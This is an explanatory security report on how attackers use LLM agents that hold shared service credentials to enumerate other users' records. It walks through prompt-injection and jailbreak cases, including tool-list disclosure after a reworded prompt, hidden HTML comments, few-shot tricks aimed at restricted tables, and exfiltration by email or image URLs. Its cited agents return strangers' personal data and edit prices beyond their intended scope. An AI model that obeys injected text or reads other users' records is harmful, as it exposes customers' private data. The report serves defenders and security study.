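# Enumeration attacks through LLM agents with service-level credentials, and why the authentication model sets their severity

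## Agents, tool calls and the credentials behind them

In an enumeration attack, someone tries to read many records by guessing their identifiers or stepping through them, such as order 1001, then 1002, then 1003. Attackers have long used this technique against websites, and a newer form targets systems built around a large language model (LLM). For example, a customer-service assistant may look up orders for thousands of people using one account of its own. Someone who can influence the model's requests can try to make it request other people's orders, and these requests look like normal traffic from a trusted application. Whether the attacker gets one customer's records or everyone's depends largely on whose credential is sent with each request.

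An agent here is a language model connected to software that carries out the actions the model requests. *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026), a draft from the US standards agency NIST, describes the general pattern. The system takes in instructions, fetches more context from other resources because of them, processes the results, may take some action, and returns a response. The enumeration attacks covered in this report begin at the fetching step.

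### One honest request

A shop's support agent might have a single tool, `get_order(order_id)`, which returns the order with that number. A customer, Ana, signs in to the shop's website and asks the agent what has happened to order 10482.

The shop's software sends the model Ana's message, the shop's standing instructions (the system prompt) and a description of the tool, which gives its name, its purpose and the one argument it takes. The model has no connection to the order database, but it can return a tool call, a structured request that names a function and its arguments. Here it calls `get_order` with 10482 as the `order_id`. The software reads the tool call and runs the matching code, which sends a request to the order service with a credential, a key that the shop issued to the support application. The order service checks the key, finds row 10482 in the database and returns the items,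 the delivery address and the courier's status. The software adds all this to the conversation and calls the model again, which writes a reply telling Ana that her parcel is due on Thursday.

OpenAI's developer guide *Function calling* describes the same round trip in five steps, and one of its sample tools fetches account details for a given user ID, so the shop's design is ordinary. Anthropic's *How tool use works* states that the model "never runs anything on its own". The model receives the tool's description and the returned result, but none of the code that runs in between. One response may contain several tool calls, and the software executes them and repeats the loop until a response contains none.

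The model picked the number 10482 in the database request, and the software supplied the key. The key never appeared in the conversation, so the model could not repeat it. But the model could have written 10483 instead, and the software would have attached the same key.

OpenAI advises developers not to make the model fill in arguments that the application already knows. If the customer has already chosen an order from a menu, the tool should take no `order_id`, and the code should pass it instead. The guide presents this as a way to reduce the model's work, but it also improves security, because an attacker who manipulates the model cannot change an argument that the model does not write. The advice is of limited use for `get_order`, because Ana typed her order number in the middle of a sentence and, in this design, the model extracts it.

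Keeping the key away from the model also takes care. Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* describes an early version of the company's hosted agent service in which model-written code ran in the same container as the credentials, so an attacker only had to get the model to read its own environment. The engineers then moved the credentials into a vault, and a separate proxy now fetches them and makes the outside call. According to VentureBeat's *Claude agents can finally connect to enterprise APIs without leaking credentials*, most production agents still carry their tokens with them. The shop's agent runs no model-written code, so its key is less exposed. But a vault only prevents theft of the key. If the key is shared, the proxy will attach it even to a request for the wrong order.

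### Who is calling, and for which record

Authentication establishes who is calling, and authorization determines what that caller may do. Booth and colleagues cover them under separate headings. On authentication, they ask what would count as strong authentication for an AI agent. On authorization, they ask how to hold an agent to "least privilege", meaning only the rights its task needs, when nobody can fully predict at deployment what it will do.

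In Ana's case, she authenticated to the website with her password, and the support application then authenticated to the order service with its key. Both checks were sound, but the second verified only the application's identity. The key is a service identity, a single account that belongs to the application and is used for every user's requests. The alternative is a user-bound credential, which names the current user and grants no more than that user's rights. Several standard token flows can produce one.

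Permission to read orders in general is separate from permission to read a particular order, such as order 10482. Checking the second is called object-level authorization, and most of the damage from enumeration attacks comes from overlooking this distinction. *How Fine Grained Authorization Solves Critical API Security Risk*, published by Auth0, a company that sells identity software, uses a bank account as its example. The code first validates the caller's access token and then checks that the caller has permission to read accounts. A third check compares the owner of the requested account with the current user. Without that check, any customer can read any account, even though the code performs the first two.

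Adding such a check to the order service would not help the shop much. The check needs a customer to compare the order against, but the key identifies only the support application, which has good reason to read every order.

### Prompt injection

Prompt injection is text that makes a model follow an attacker's instructions. It is direct if the attacker is the user and types it into the shop's chat window, and indirect if it arrives in content that the agent reads, such as an email, a product review, or the gift message in an order, which `get_order` would return to the model.

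The name "prompt injection" recalls SQL injection, an older attack in which someone types a fragment of database language into a web form and the database executes it. Programmers can reliably prevent SQL injection with parameterised queries, which send the command and the user's values to the database engine separately, so it never interprets a value as a command. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, written for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre in December 2025, David C argues that the comparison is misleading because a language model has no such separation. The system prompt, Ana's question and the text of the gift message all reach the model as one sequence of tokens (words and fragments of words), and the model predicts what comes next. His example is a recruiter's tool that scores CVs. If a candidate hides a sentence in a CV telling the model to approve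 it, the model may treat that sentence as it treats the recruiter's instructions.

Developers can train a model to prioritize its actual instructions over text that only looks like instructions, mark untrusted text, or scan for known attack phrases. David C grants that some of these measures make attacks harder, but he is wary of blocking phrases because attackers can keep rewording them. He thinks prompt injection may never have a complete fix like the one for SQL injection. A model might refuse nearly every malicious request, but the shop still couldn't treat it as a security boundary because refusal isn't guaranteed.

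Quarkslab's *Agentic AI the confused deputy problem* demonstrates this with a tool similar to `get_order`. The security firm built a mock medical assistant with a tool that takes a `patient_id` and returns that patient's history. Logged in as patient 1, the tester asked for another patient's record and got it. This hardly counts as injection, since the system prompt had not forbidden the request. The tester then added a line restricting the assistant to the logged-in patient, and the same request failed. Next, the tester gave the assistant an HTML file disguised as a diabetes study, with a request for patient 2's history in a hidden comment. The assistant read the file and returned the record.

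The model was Claude 3 Haiku, from March 2024, so the ease of the attack is poor evidence about current models. The more lasting finding is that the tool fetched data for any identifier it received. Quarkslab proposed two fixes. The first compares the requested `patient_id` with the user in the current login session and refuses the request if they don't match. The second removes the argument and takes the patient's identity from the session, much as OpenAI recommends for order numbers the application already knows. Once the tool was fixed, the attack in the hidden comment failed even with the weak system prompt restored.

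Both repairs require the tool's code to have access to the user's session. In the mock assistant it did, because everything ran inside one web application. The shop's order service is separate and receives the key but not the user's identity. The agent's software therefore has to either make the comparison before it sends the request or include the user's identity in the request.

### The same flaw without a model

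Web developers knew about this failure long before anyone connected a language model to a database. For example, a customer opens a page whose address ends in 10482, changes the ending to 10483, and sees a stranger's order. The traditional name is insecure direct object reference (IDOR), but people who work on APIs, the interfaces through which programs call one another, call it broken object-level authorization (BOLA).

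CISA's *Preventing Web Application Access Control Abuse* (2023), a joint advisory from American and Australian security agencies, defines the flaw as an application using an identifier to access a record directly without properly checking the authentication or authorization of whoever submitted the request. The flaw is "horizontal" when users reach data belonging to others at their own privilege level, such as another shopper's order, and "vertical" when they reach data that requires a higher level. The identifier can be in the URL, a form field, a cookie or the body of a request, and attackers have tools for altering all of these.

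An enumeration attack can expose a very large number of records, because a program that can fetch one record it shouldn't can usually fetch the next. CISA lists a 2019 incident that exposed more than 800 million personal financial files, including bank statements and mortgage payment documents. It also lists a 2012 breach in which an attacker collected the personal data of over 100,000 mobile device owners from a telecoms company's public website.

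The Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP), a community body that ranks common weaknesses, puts broken object-level authorization first in its 2023 API list (API1:2023). The table in WSO2's *OWASP API Security Top 10* shows a separate entry, API5, for broken function-level authorization, so OWASP too treats permission to use a function and permission to read a record as different things. Auth0 notes that the broader category of broken access control ranked first in OWASP's companion list for web applications in both 2021 and 2025.

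*OpenAPI Specification Extended Security Scheme* (2022) calls a wrong or missing check on the record "a symptom of sloppy programming". CISA's explanation for why this simple mistake persists is probably closer to the truth. Each application has its own rules about who may see what, so no standard library can supply the check. ISACA's *Reviewing the 2023 OWASP API Top 10* adds that servers often do not keep full track of what each client is doing, and rely on the object IDs that the client sends to decide which records to open.

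Long random identifiers are much harder to guess. CISA recommends them but warns against treating possession of an identifier as permission to access the record. Auth0 makes the same point with its bank account example, in which an attacker who finds the identifier some other way can still access the account.

The shop's agent has the old flaw, but the attacker can only write text in the chat, and the model composes the request that an attacker on a website would edit directly. That may make the attack less reliable, but the order service still opens whichever record the identifier names. The website could usually at least identify the logged-in customer, though it didn't use that information to restrict access.

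### Hardy's compiler

The classic account of a program in this position is Hardy's *The Confused Deputy* (1988), which he called a nearly true story. It is set at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Tymshare kept a compiler, a program that translates source code into something a machine can run, in a directory named SYSX. Users could name a file to receive the compiler's debugging output. The compiler also recorded statistics about its own use in a file in SYSX, so the staff gave it a licence to write to any file in that directory.

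The billing records were in SYSX too. A user learned the name of the billing file and gave it to the compiler as the place for the debugging output. The compiler passed the name to the operating system, which allowed the write because the compiler held a licence for SYSX, and the debugging output overwrote the company's billing information.

Hardy considered the obvious repairs and found a problem with each. The compiler could refuse names in other directories, but users had good reasons to write there. It could refuse names in SYSX, but somebody with legitimate access to SYSX might want output in it. It could refuse the billing file by name, but there were other sensitive files, and the list would need revising whenever the staff added one. The output code was correct when its programmers wrote it and became wrong only when the compiler got its licence. `get_order` could become unsafe in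 the same way. It is harmless in a tool for staff who may read every order, but it would leak orders if the shop connected it, unchanged, to a customer chat.

Hardy concluded that the compiler served "two masters". It held authority from both the user who ran it and its licence, and it had no way to specify to the operating system which one to use for a given file. Tymshare added a system call for switching between them, so that a request for the billing file on the user's authority would fail. Some applications soon needed more than two authorities, and the rules for opening a file kept growing. Hardy preferred capabilities, references that both identify a file and authorise its use, so that a user could hand the compiler only a file that the user was already able to write. GNU's *Confused deputy* notes that the problem can arise when designation and authorization are separated. The shop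 separates them by design, since the order number that designates an order can come from an attacker, while the key that authorises the request comes from the shop.

A program is a confused deputy when someone induces it to use authority that it has and they lack. The support agent resembles the compiler in two ways. First, its authority is real. Nobody stole the key or forged anything, and the order service is right to accept it. Second, its requests do not identify whose authority should apply. The order service receives only "Get order 10483, for the support application", whether a clerk, the order's owner or a stranger prompted the request.

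Something very like this seems to have happened to Meta in June 2026. According to Stack Overflow's *AI agents are a confused deputy with the keys to your kingdom*, attackers asked Meta's AI support assistant to attach their own email address to other people's Instagram accounts, and took over more than twenty thousand of them without guessing passwords or writing an exploit.

Hardy's compiler differs from a model in that it was a fixed program, so an engineer could in principle list every occasion on which it opened a file. A model's next tool call depends on all the text in its context. David C therefore calls language models "inherently confusable", meaning that a classical confused deputy can be fixed, but designers can only make a model's confusion less likely and less harmful. He advises them to assume that the attacker has direct access to every tool the model can call, and to enforce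 limits in ordinary software outside the model. He also repeats a rule from an online exchange between the programmers Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista, that when a model processes text from some party, its privileges should drop to that party's. For the shop, this would mean that while the agent is answering Ana, `get_order` can return only Ana's orders, whatever number the model writes.

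## How an enumeration attack runs, step by step

An attacker who wants the shop's order records must learn what the agent can look up and what order numbers look like. He must then make the model call `get_order` with many of those numbers, collect the results and get them out of the system. Ben, a customer with one order of his own, can do all this from the chat window. Someone who can only plant text where the agent will read it, such as in a gift message, has a harder job, mainly because the agent's replies go to somebody else.

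The security company Tenable ran most of this sequence in December 2025, against an agent that it had built for the purpose.

### Tenable's travel agent

Tenable's *Microsoft Copilot Studio Security Risk* (2025) describes a travel-booking agent made with Copilot Studio, a Microsoft product that lets employees build agents without writing code. The researchers filled a file in SharePoint, Microsoft's system for storing and sharing company data, with invented customer names and card details. They gave the agent separate actions to create, fetch and change a reservation, plus a price list for extras. Clients could book and edit trips without an employee's help.

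The researchers tried to restrict the agent in two ways. According to SecurityBrief, their instructions required it to verify a customer's identity before sharing any information or changing a booking. They also used SharePoint's "get item" action, which takes one reservation ID, instead of "get items", which retrieves several records, so that a user could view only one reservation at a time.

When the researchers asked the agent which tools it had, it refused. They then reworded the question to look like part of the agent's own instructions, a variant of a known injection, and it listed every action with its name and description. Next they asked for reservations 23 to 25 in one ordinary message that contained no injection. The agent ran "get item" once per number and returned the card details for all three in a single reply.

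They also had the agent change the price of a trip from $1,000 to $0, which it could do because the permission to edit a reservation covered the price as well as the dates and number of guests. Like the enumeration, this was possible because a tool could do more than its designers intended.

"Get item" limited how much one call could return, but not how many calls the model could make. The identity rule was only a text instruction to the model, and the action worked whether or not the model followed it. Tenable, which sells products for securing AI systems, gives no success rate, so the test shows that the attack can work but not how often. The test retrieved only three reservations, but nothing in the design made reservation 26 harder to get than reservation 25.

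### Learning which tools exist

The model has the tool descriptions in its context. This stage succeeds only if the model discloses them or the attacker can infer what they contain. Ben can infer a good deal. A support agent on a shop's website can presumably look up orders, and he can test this by asking about his own. He would still like to know whether the lookup also accepts a name or an email address, whether there is a search function, and whether the agent can send messages.

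The system prompt often contains the tool names and arguments an attacker needs. In Quarkslab's mock medical assistant, it named the lookup function and its `patient_id` argument. Landerer, Martinez and colleagues studied 20 plugins that add LLM chatbots to websites and found that three of them, used by more than 500 sites, exposed their system prompts. Keeping the prompt and the tool list secret probably slows an attacker down a little, but it can't do much more, because a wrong guess about a tool uses up only one chat message.

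### Finding the form of the identifiers

The attacker also needs identifiers with a fair chance of belonging to real records. Ben knows the format from his own order number. If he places a second order the next day and its number is 48 higher, he can suspect that the shop numbers its orders consecutively and took 47 others in between.

*AuthProbe* (Barach, 2026) describes how sequential applicant numbers exposed records on McHire, a recruitment chatbot platform, in 2025. Two researchers logged in to a dormant test account whose username and password were both 123456. They found an internal address that accepted an applicant number, and by counting downwards they could retrieve any applicant's chat transcript and contact details. About 64 million records were accessible this way. The vendor disputes the real-world scale and says that the researchers viewed only a handful. The researchers sent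 their requests straight to the API without going through a model, but an agent's lookup tool over the same records would have had the same weakness.

AuthProbe is a scanner that tests APIs for missing object-level authorization. One of its checks imitates the attack by taking an identifier that the tester owns and trying the numbers just above and below it. Another check compares error replies. Some APIs return "forbidden" for another user's record and "not found" for an unused number, so an attacker can learn which identifiers are real without reading any records. A well-built service returns "not found" in both cases. An agent could reveal the same difference in its own words if its tool passes the error text back to the model.

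Some lookups accept identifiers that the attacker already has. Tenable (2026) reported that Yuma AI's shop chatbot, which several online shops use, gave a customer's purchases and shipping address to anyone who entered an order number or email address, without requiring a login. The advisory lists no known solution. Email addresses appear in marketing lists and old breaches, so a shop that switches to unguessable order numbers gains little if its agent also looks up orders by email.

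### Making the agent repeat the lookup

For the attack to work at this stage, the model must be free to write the identifier itself and must comply with the request, which some models do more readily than others. The surrounding software must execute every tool call without checking the identifier against the current user. The order service must also answer, which it will because it authenticates only the shop's trusted application.

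Repeating the lookup takes Ben almost no effort, because the tool loop keeps running for as long as the model requests more lookups. Anthropic's ready-made loop stops earlier only if the developer has set a maximum number of rounds. Ben can ask for fifty orders in one message and wait. If the model stops after ten, he can ask for the next ten or open a new chat.

*From Prompt Injection to Web Exploitation* (Tsigkopoulos and Ntantogian, 2026) describes a public report from November 2025 of this attack on a real shop's chatbot. The shop's order IDs consisted of a fixed prefix and six digits. The chatbot extracted the ID from the customer's message and passed it to a lookup function, which queried the database without checking whether the person had logged in or owned the order. The tester first asked for the contact email on one order, then for the street and city, and then for the shipping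 details of several orders at once. The chatbot returned other customers' email addresses and full shipping information, and no rate limit slowed the requests.

Quarkslab's assistant had the same gap, even though patients had to log in before they could chat. The function behind its tool looked up a patient's name, date of birth, username, email address and medical history. The comment hidden in the HTML file caused the assistant to fetch only patient 2's record, but the patient numbers were small integers, and the function would presumably have returned patient 3's record as readily.

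Attackers can sometimes tamper with the conversation history. A model keeps no memory between calls, so the software resends the whole exchange each time, and some chatbots take that history from the visitor's browser. Landerer and colleagues found that 8 of the 20 plugins they studied, used by over 1,500 websites, did not verify this history. On such a site, Ben could add fake earlier turns, such as one in which the assistant confirmed that he works for the shop.

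### Collecting the results and getting them out

The model has to copy the orders it retrieves into a reply. The orders must contain data useful to the attacker, and the data must fit in the reply. Zenity's *AgentFlayer* put the capacity of one Copilot Studio agent at about 100 rows of data per round, and a model with fifty orders to report may summarise them unless the user insists on details. An attacker can work around these limits by asking for fewer fields, as the tester of the shop chatbot did.

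Ben's attack ends there, because the reply appears on his own screen. If an attacker instead hides the injection in a gift message, the agent reads it while helping Ana. If the injection works, strangers' orders appear in Ana's chat. The shop then has a privacy breach, but the attacker has received nothing.

Quarkslab's tester uploaded the HTML file containing the hidden comment and also read the assistant's answer, so the data did not need to be sent anywhere else. If an innocent patient had uploaded the same file, patient 2's history would have appeared on the uploader's screen, and the file's author would not have seen it.

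An attacker who plants poisoned content therefore also needs an outbound channel, some way for the agent's output to reach them. Willison (2025), in *Supabase MCP can leak your entire SQL database*, uses "lethal trifecta" for the combination of private data, exposure to malicious instructions and a means of sending data to the attacker. A malicious user can both give the instructions and receive the data through the chat window.

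Email is the most obvious channel. Zenity built a replica of a customer-service agent that McKinsey had made in Copilot Studio and Microsoft had shown on YouTube. The agent started work whenever a message arrived in its inbox, whoever had sent it. Zenity's researchers first emailed it instructions to disclose its tools and the names of its data sources, and it replied with both. Their second email used those names, and the agent returned an entire customer file. A third told it how to use its "get records" tool on Salesforce, the customer database, and it replied with dozens of full records, as many as fitted in one email. Nobody at the victim company would have had to click on anything.

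Microsoft rated the flaw critical and issued a fix in April 2025, two months after the report. Zenity's tests suggest the fix was mainly a classifier that filters out injection prompts before they reach the agent. The original emails no longer work, but Zenity expects that others would. The agent's replies also helped the researchers, who could learn the tool names in one round and use them in the next. The author of a gift message, by contrast, has to write the entire attack in advance and may never find out why it failed.

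A channel can also be a database field that the attacker can read. Willison discusses a case involving Supabase, a database host, and its server for the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard way of connecting tools to models. The security firm General Analysis imagined a developer asking a coding assistant to list the latest support tickets, one of which contains instructions from an attacker. The assistant had a credential called `service_role`, which bypasses the database's rules about who may read which rows. Supabase's *Defense in Depth for MCP Servers* (2025) describes how the assistant could copy private data from the database into a text field that the attacker could see. An agent can leak data this way without an email tool if it has permission to write to a record that the attacker can open.

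Data can also leave by less visible routes. If a chat window loads images from any address the model writes, stolen data can leave as part of the address. TechRadar's *Microsoft 365 Copilot can be turned into a one-click data theft tool* reports a more elaborate attack of this kind, since patched, in which researchers at Varonis combined a prompt injection with a flaw in how Copilot handled HTML and another in the search engine Bing. The attack could take data from a victim's inbox and stored files. CSO reported that Capsule Security found that agents reading public web forms could follow instructions an attacker had typed into a form and send customer records to the attacker's server.

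The shop's agent has only the `get_order` tool, and its chat window displays plain text, so whoever writes a gift message has no way to receive anything from it. Ben can still attack it freely. If the shop added a tool for emailing order confirmations to an address of the customer's choice, the gift message's writer would have a way to receive data.

### The cost of guessing

Ben doesn't know which order numbers are real, so some of his calls will find nothing. If he picks numbers at random from the possible range and never repeats one, the expected result is simple to work out:

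Expected records = calls × share of possible identifiers in use

Suppose the shop has 200,000 orders scattered evenly over the million possible six-digit numbers. One number in five is in use, so 500 calls should get Ben about 100 records, usually between 80 and 120. If the shop numbers its orders consecutively and Ben counts down from his own, he gets nearly 500, missing only where the shop has deleted an order or skipped a number.

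Guessing is impractical when identifiers are drawn at random from a large enough range. A version 4 UUID, a common format, has 122 random bits, which allow about 5 × 10³⁶ values. If the same 200,000 orders used these identifiers, an attacker making 500 calls, or even 500 billion, would almost certainly find none of them.

| How the shop numbers 200,000 orders | Expected records from 500 calls | Average calls per record |
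|---|---|---|
| Consecutively | nearly 500 | about 1 |
| At random, six digits | 100 | 5 |
| At random, nine digits | 0.1 | 5,000 |
| At random, 122 bits | effectively 0 | about 3 × 10³¹ |

The nine-digit row resembles Spree, an e-commerce platform. GitHub Security Lab (2026) found that Spree displayed completed guest orders to anyone who supplied the order number, without also requiring a secret token as it should have. Spree generates these numbers securely but gives them only nine digits by default. According to the advisory, collecting every guest order would take a billion requests, or 115 days at a constant 100 requests per second. Spree's developers published fixes ten days after the report.

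An attacker would need 115 days only to collect the complete set. If a Spree shop had 200,000 guest orders, an attacker working at that speed would find one about every 50 seconds and have about 1,700 by the end of the first day.

An agent is much slower than a script that sends web requests directly. If the shop's agent makes 20 calls per turn and each turn takes ten seconds, Ben gets two guesses per second. Nine-digit numbers offer decent protection against enumeration through a chat window, because at that rate he would wait around 40 minutes for each record and need almost 16 years to try the full billion. Consecutive numbers offer no protection, since he would still collect over 7,000 orders an hour. He could also speed up either attack by running several chats at once.

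The formula assumes that Ben guesses at random, but a sensible attacker would soon change strategy. Rapid7 (2022) tested an online shop where visitors could view any order by changing an eight-digit number in the URL. The page showed the customer's name, billing address and phone number, and the last four digits of the payment card. The order numbers in use were unevenly spread over the range. Uneven spacing doesn't change the average for purely random guesses, but an attacker who starts near a number known to be real can find more records with the same number of calls. If 80 per cent of the numbers around Ben's own order are in use, 500 calls there yield 400 records, even if the rest of the range is nearly empty.

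### Tools that need no guessing

This arithmetic applies to a tool that takes one identifier and returns one record. Many agents have less restrictive tools, which let the attacker skip the search for valid identifiers.

A search or list tool returns real records by design. If the shop gave its agent a `list_orders` tool that returned 100 orders per page, Ben could read all 200,000 in 2,000 calls, and 500 calls would get him 50,000 records instead of 100. Random order numbers would protect the shop no better than consecutive ones, because the tool supplies them. The "get records" tool in Zenity's replica worked this way, so the researchers never had to guess a customer number. Tenable's researchers avoided "get items" for the same reason. Their choice helped somewhat, because an attacker using "get item" has to name each reservation.

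Free-form SQL gives an attacker more reach, because the model translates a question into a database query and the software runs whatever the model has written. The attacker needs the name of a table, which the agent sometimes provides. Black Lantern Security's *Artificial Foolishness* (2026) describes a tester who found a development version of a chatbot on a client's network, exposed to the internet. The tester tried prompt injection for an hour without success, and the chatbot recognised even disguised attempts to extract its system prompt. But it explained that it turned users' requests into SQL, displayed the queries and listed the tables. When the tester asked for everything in a table of customer data, it replied that the table was too large and offered the first 100 rows. The tester accepted and received 100 rows of real, sensitive customer data, and the client took the system down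 the same day.

That chatbot had good defences against injection, but they were irrelevant because its job was to answer questions about the tables. Other designs are somewhat harder to attack. In *Unveiling AI Agent Vulnerabilities Part IV*, Park built a test agent over a sample database that held both customers' own data and restricted tables. A direct request for employee records failed. Park then got the model to reveal the name of the employee table and gave it made-up example questions and answers in which the logged-in user appeared to have access to that table. The model wrote the forbidden query, and the database ran it.

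Parameterised queries don't solve this, because the model writes the whole query, not just a value inside it. Tsigkopoulos and Ntantogian recommend restricting what the database accepts from the agent, with a read-only account and a list of permitted tables. Those limits would keep an attacker out of the employee table, but they wouldn't separate Ana's orders from anyone else's, because all the orders are in the same table.

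A tool that fetches URLs can expose just as much data. Tsigkopoulos and Ntantogian built TicketOracle, a mock concert-ticket site whose assistant had a single tool for retrieving event data from any URL the model supplied. The same server had an administrative page listing users with their phone numbers and addresses. The page accepted requests only from the server itself, so an outsider could not open it in a browser, but the assistant could because it ran on that server. The attacker only has to guess a URL such as `/admin/users`, which follows a common naming convention, and one correct guess returns the list of users.

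With code execution, the attacker still has to guess identifiers, but wrong guesses add almost nothing to the model's context. Normally each result passes through the model, so if an order takes up 300 tokens, 500 orders fill 150,000 tokens of context, and every failed lookup adds a little more. Anthropic's *Programmatic tool calling* describes a feature in which the model writes a short program that calls the tools itself. In its example, checking the expenses of 20 employees normally takes 20 round trips through the model. With the feature, one script performs all 20 lookups and filters the results, so only the names of those who overspent enter the model's context.

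The same script could try 500 order numbers, discard the misses and print the addresses it found. The model would have to comply only once, when it writes the loop, and would have no later chance to detect that the orders belong to different people. Developers have to enable the feature for each tool, and the shop can still see the lookups. The script pauses at every call while the shop's own software fetches the record, so that software would receive 500 separate requests during one customer's conversation, each with the order number written out. Anthropic also counts each call separately towards its rate limits.

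## What the downstream service sees under a shared service identity

Ben has one order of his own, number 10530. He asks the support agent about it, and then asks about 10482, which is Ana's. If the model complies, the agent's software sends the order service two requests:

| | Ben's own order | Ana's order |
|---|---|---|
| Request | read order 10530 | read order 10482 |
| Credential | the support application's key | the support application's key |
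| Caller | support application | support application |
| Permission required | read orders | read orders |
| Customer in the chat | not sent | not sent |
| Result | order 10530 | order 10482 |

The order service checks both requests properly. The key is valid, and its holder has permission to read orders. The requests differ only in the order number, which doesn't show who asked.

The second request looks ordinary. When Ana asked about her parcel, the software sent exactly the request in the right-hand column, with the same key. Any rule that made the order service refuse Ben's request would also block Ana's.

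If a developer adds a `customer_id` argument to `get_order` to tell the service who is asking, ordinary code has to fill it in from the login session. If the model fills it in, Ben can try to make the model write Ana's customer number as well.

### What the log leaves out

The order service can log only what it receives, so its log has the same gap:

```
14:02:11  support-app  read order 10530  OK
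14:02:19  support-app  read order 10482  OK
```

Suppose Ana reports that a stranger knows her home address. The shop can search the log to find when order 10482 was read, but the caller is always the support application. The agent made some of those reads to answer Ana's own questions, but an investigator can't tell from this log which ones, or who prompted the others. If the shop later has to notify everyone whose data Ben saw, it has only a list of all the orders the agent read that day, most of which it read for their owners.

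If the agent's software stores each tool call with the conversation and the logged-in customer, investigators can later trace a request to that customer. However, the order service still has no basis for refusing the request when it arrives.

Cloud platforms can have the same problem. Amazon Bedrock AgentCore, an AWS service, runs agents for other companies. A developer can attach a role, which is an identity with a set of permissions, to an agent. Elastic's *AWS Bedrock AgentCore Resource Created with IAM Execution Role* explains that all code running there then takes on the role's identity. A log of the role's actions would not by itself show which user was chatting with the agent.

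Twenty extra lookups are also hard to spot from traffic volume, because the support application is probably one of the order service's busiest callers. If the service limits requests per caller, all the shop's customers share one allowance, and Ben can use it up before Ana makes a request.

### Why teams share one credential

The simplest reason is that a service identity is easier to set up. The shop creates one key, grants it one permission and stores it in one place. With user-bound credentials, the order service needs some way to recognise every customer, and the agent needs a valid credential for whoever is chatting.

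Some agents are meant to share access. Duffy (2026), writing on a Microsoft support forum, wanted colleagues to get answers from ServiceNow, a business software platform, by asking his agent. He thought his own read-only access was enough, so he looked for a way to make the agent use his account for everyone. A setting called "maker-provided credentials" did this. Sharing an account this way is sensible for data that the whole company may read.

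Performance is another reason to use a shared account. Opening a database connection takes time, so applications usually keep a pool of open connections and lend one to each request. Pooling works best when every connection logs in with the same account, because any free connection can then serve any customer. If each customer had a separate database login, a connection opened for Ana couldn't serve Ben, and the shop would need far more connections.

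Older systems may have no accounts for an application's end users. A warehouse database from the 1990s might have logins for a dozen clerks but none for the shop's customers, who appear in it only as records. Until someone adds a layer in front of the database that can identify individual customers, an application can connect only as one of the clerks or as itself.

Some jobs have no user present. If the shop runs an agent every night to find late parcels and write apologies, nobody is logged in whose rights the agent could use. According to Microsoft's documentation for Copilot Studio, if an administrator forbids agents to use their makers' credentials, every tool call needs a live user sign-in, so agents that start on a schedule or run in the background fail.

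Whether tools can require the user to sign in also depends on the chat channel. According to a separate Microsoft page, Teams, SharePoint and custom websites support this, but mobile apps and the demonstration website do not.

### The trusted subsystem

The shop's website had a shared key long before the agent arrived, and the order service couldn't tell Ana from Ben then either. The website's own code made the comparison:

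```
order = order_service.get(order_id)
if order.customer_id != session.customer_id:
    return "Order not found"
```

Here `session.customer_id` comes from the login, so a visitor cannot change it by editing the order number in the URL. Software architects call this design a trusted subsystem. The downstream service treats the application's credential as a sign that the application has already authorised the request.

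When a website uses a shared service identity, a single missing check in its code can expose every record, because nothing behind the website will catch the mistake. Insecure direct object references often arise this way. But the code is fixed, so a reviewer can read it, and a tester can log in as one customer, request another customer's order and confirm that the website blocks the request. The same check will then run the same way tomorrow, whatever the customer types into the search box.

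The shop's agent bypasses that comparison because `get_order` calls the order service directly, while the comparison is in the code for the website's order page. The order service still relies on the application in front of it to authorise requests, but the model now chooses the order number. A rule in the system prompt doesn't restore the comparison, as Tenable showed with its travel agent.

A trusted subsystem can still include a model if fixed code between the model and the order service checks that the order belongs to the customer. Quarkslab's repaired medical assistant did this kind of check. On a website, the programmer decides where each page fetches a record and can put the check there, but an agent may call any of its tools at any point in a conversation, with any arguments the model writes. The check therefore has to be in every tool that returns private records, or in one place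 that all tool calls pass through.

### What agent frameworks check

Developers often leave tool calls to a framework, a library that sends the conversation to the model, reads its reply and runs the tools. They might reasonably hope that the framework also checks whether a call is allowed.

Mellafe Zuvic (2026), in *Capability Gates Are Not Authorization*, tested this hope in a June 2026 audit of the public source code of three popular toolkits. He examined two general frameworks, LangChain (with its companion LangGraph) and LlamaIndex, and the Stripe Agent Toolkit, which connects agents to the payment company Stripe. He looked for code that runs after the model writes a tool call and before the tool acts, compares the actual argument values with an authorization policy, and blocks the call if the values violate the policy or the check itself fails.

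None of the three has such a check by default, but all have what he calls capability gating, which limits the tools or actions available to an agent.

| Toolkit | Default limits on a call | What it doesn't authorise |
|---|---|---|
| LangChain and LangGraph | The named tool must exist, and the arguments must usually have the right form | The argument values |
| LlamaIndex | The named tool must exist | The argument values |
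| Stripe Agent Toolkit | The developer must have allowed the action, and the Stripe key must permit it | Values such as the amount, customer, payment and redirect address |

A format check can confirm that `order_id` is a whole number. Both 10530 and 10482 are whole numbers, so both of Ben's requests pass.

The frameworks do let developers add more. LangChain can notify other code when a tool runs, but that code's reply doesn't reliably stop the call. Developers can also make LangChain wait for a person's approval, or write a similar pause into a LlamaIndex tool. If the model calls a tool that doesn't exist, LlamaIndex returns a message saying so but doesn't treat the call as a security event, so an attacker guessing at tool names would set off no alarm by default.

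Mellafe Zuvic also tested the gap. He built LangChain tools over a mock payment system and passed the framework a prewritten call that redirected a merchant's payouts to an attacker's account. LangChain's normal code carried out the call, while ScopeGate, a control he designed, blocked an identical one. In a companion test, LlamaIndex also carried out the call without ScopeGate in place. The LangChain test didn't involve a model, so it shows only what the framework does after receiving a bad call.

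The audit covers specific versions of the public code. Mellafe Zuvic tested no live services, reported no formal vulnerabilities, and makes no claim about what Stripe's remote tool server may check internally. His main concern was tools that change something, such as refunds and payouts. The same code also runs read-only tools, so the finding should apply to `get_order`, but he didn't test an enumeration attack.

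Whether this is a fault in the frameworks is also debatable. LangChain can't check whether order 10482 belongs to Ana unless the developer specifies where to look. Developers can put an ownership check inside the tool, and all three toolkits will run it. We can't tell from the audit how many developers do this. It shows only that if the developer doesn't add a check, the toolkits don't verify ownership, and the model's output serves as the authorization.

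### Agents that run on their author's account

Some platforms offer a shared credential as a menu option. In Copilot Studio, a tool can connect to other services with the personal account of the agent's maker, the person who built it. Everyone who uses the agent then works through that account. Microsoft warns that users might retrieve information or perform actions permitted only to the maker.

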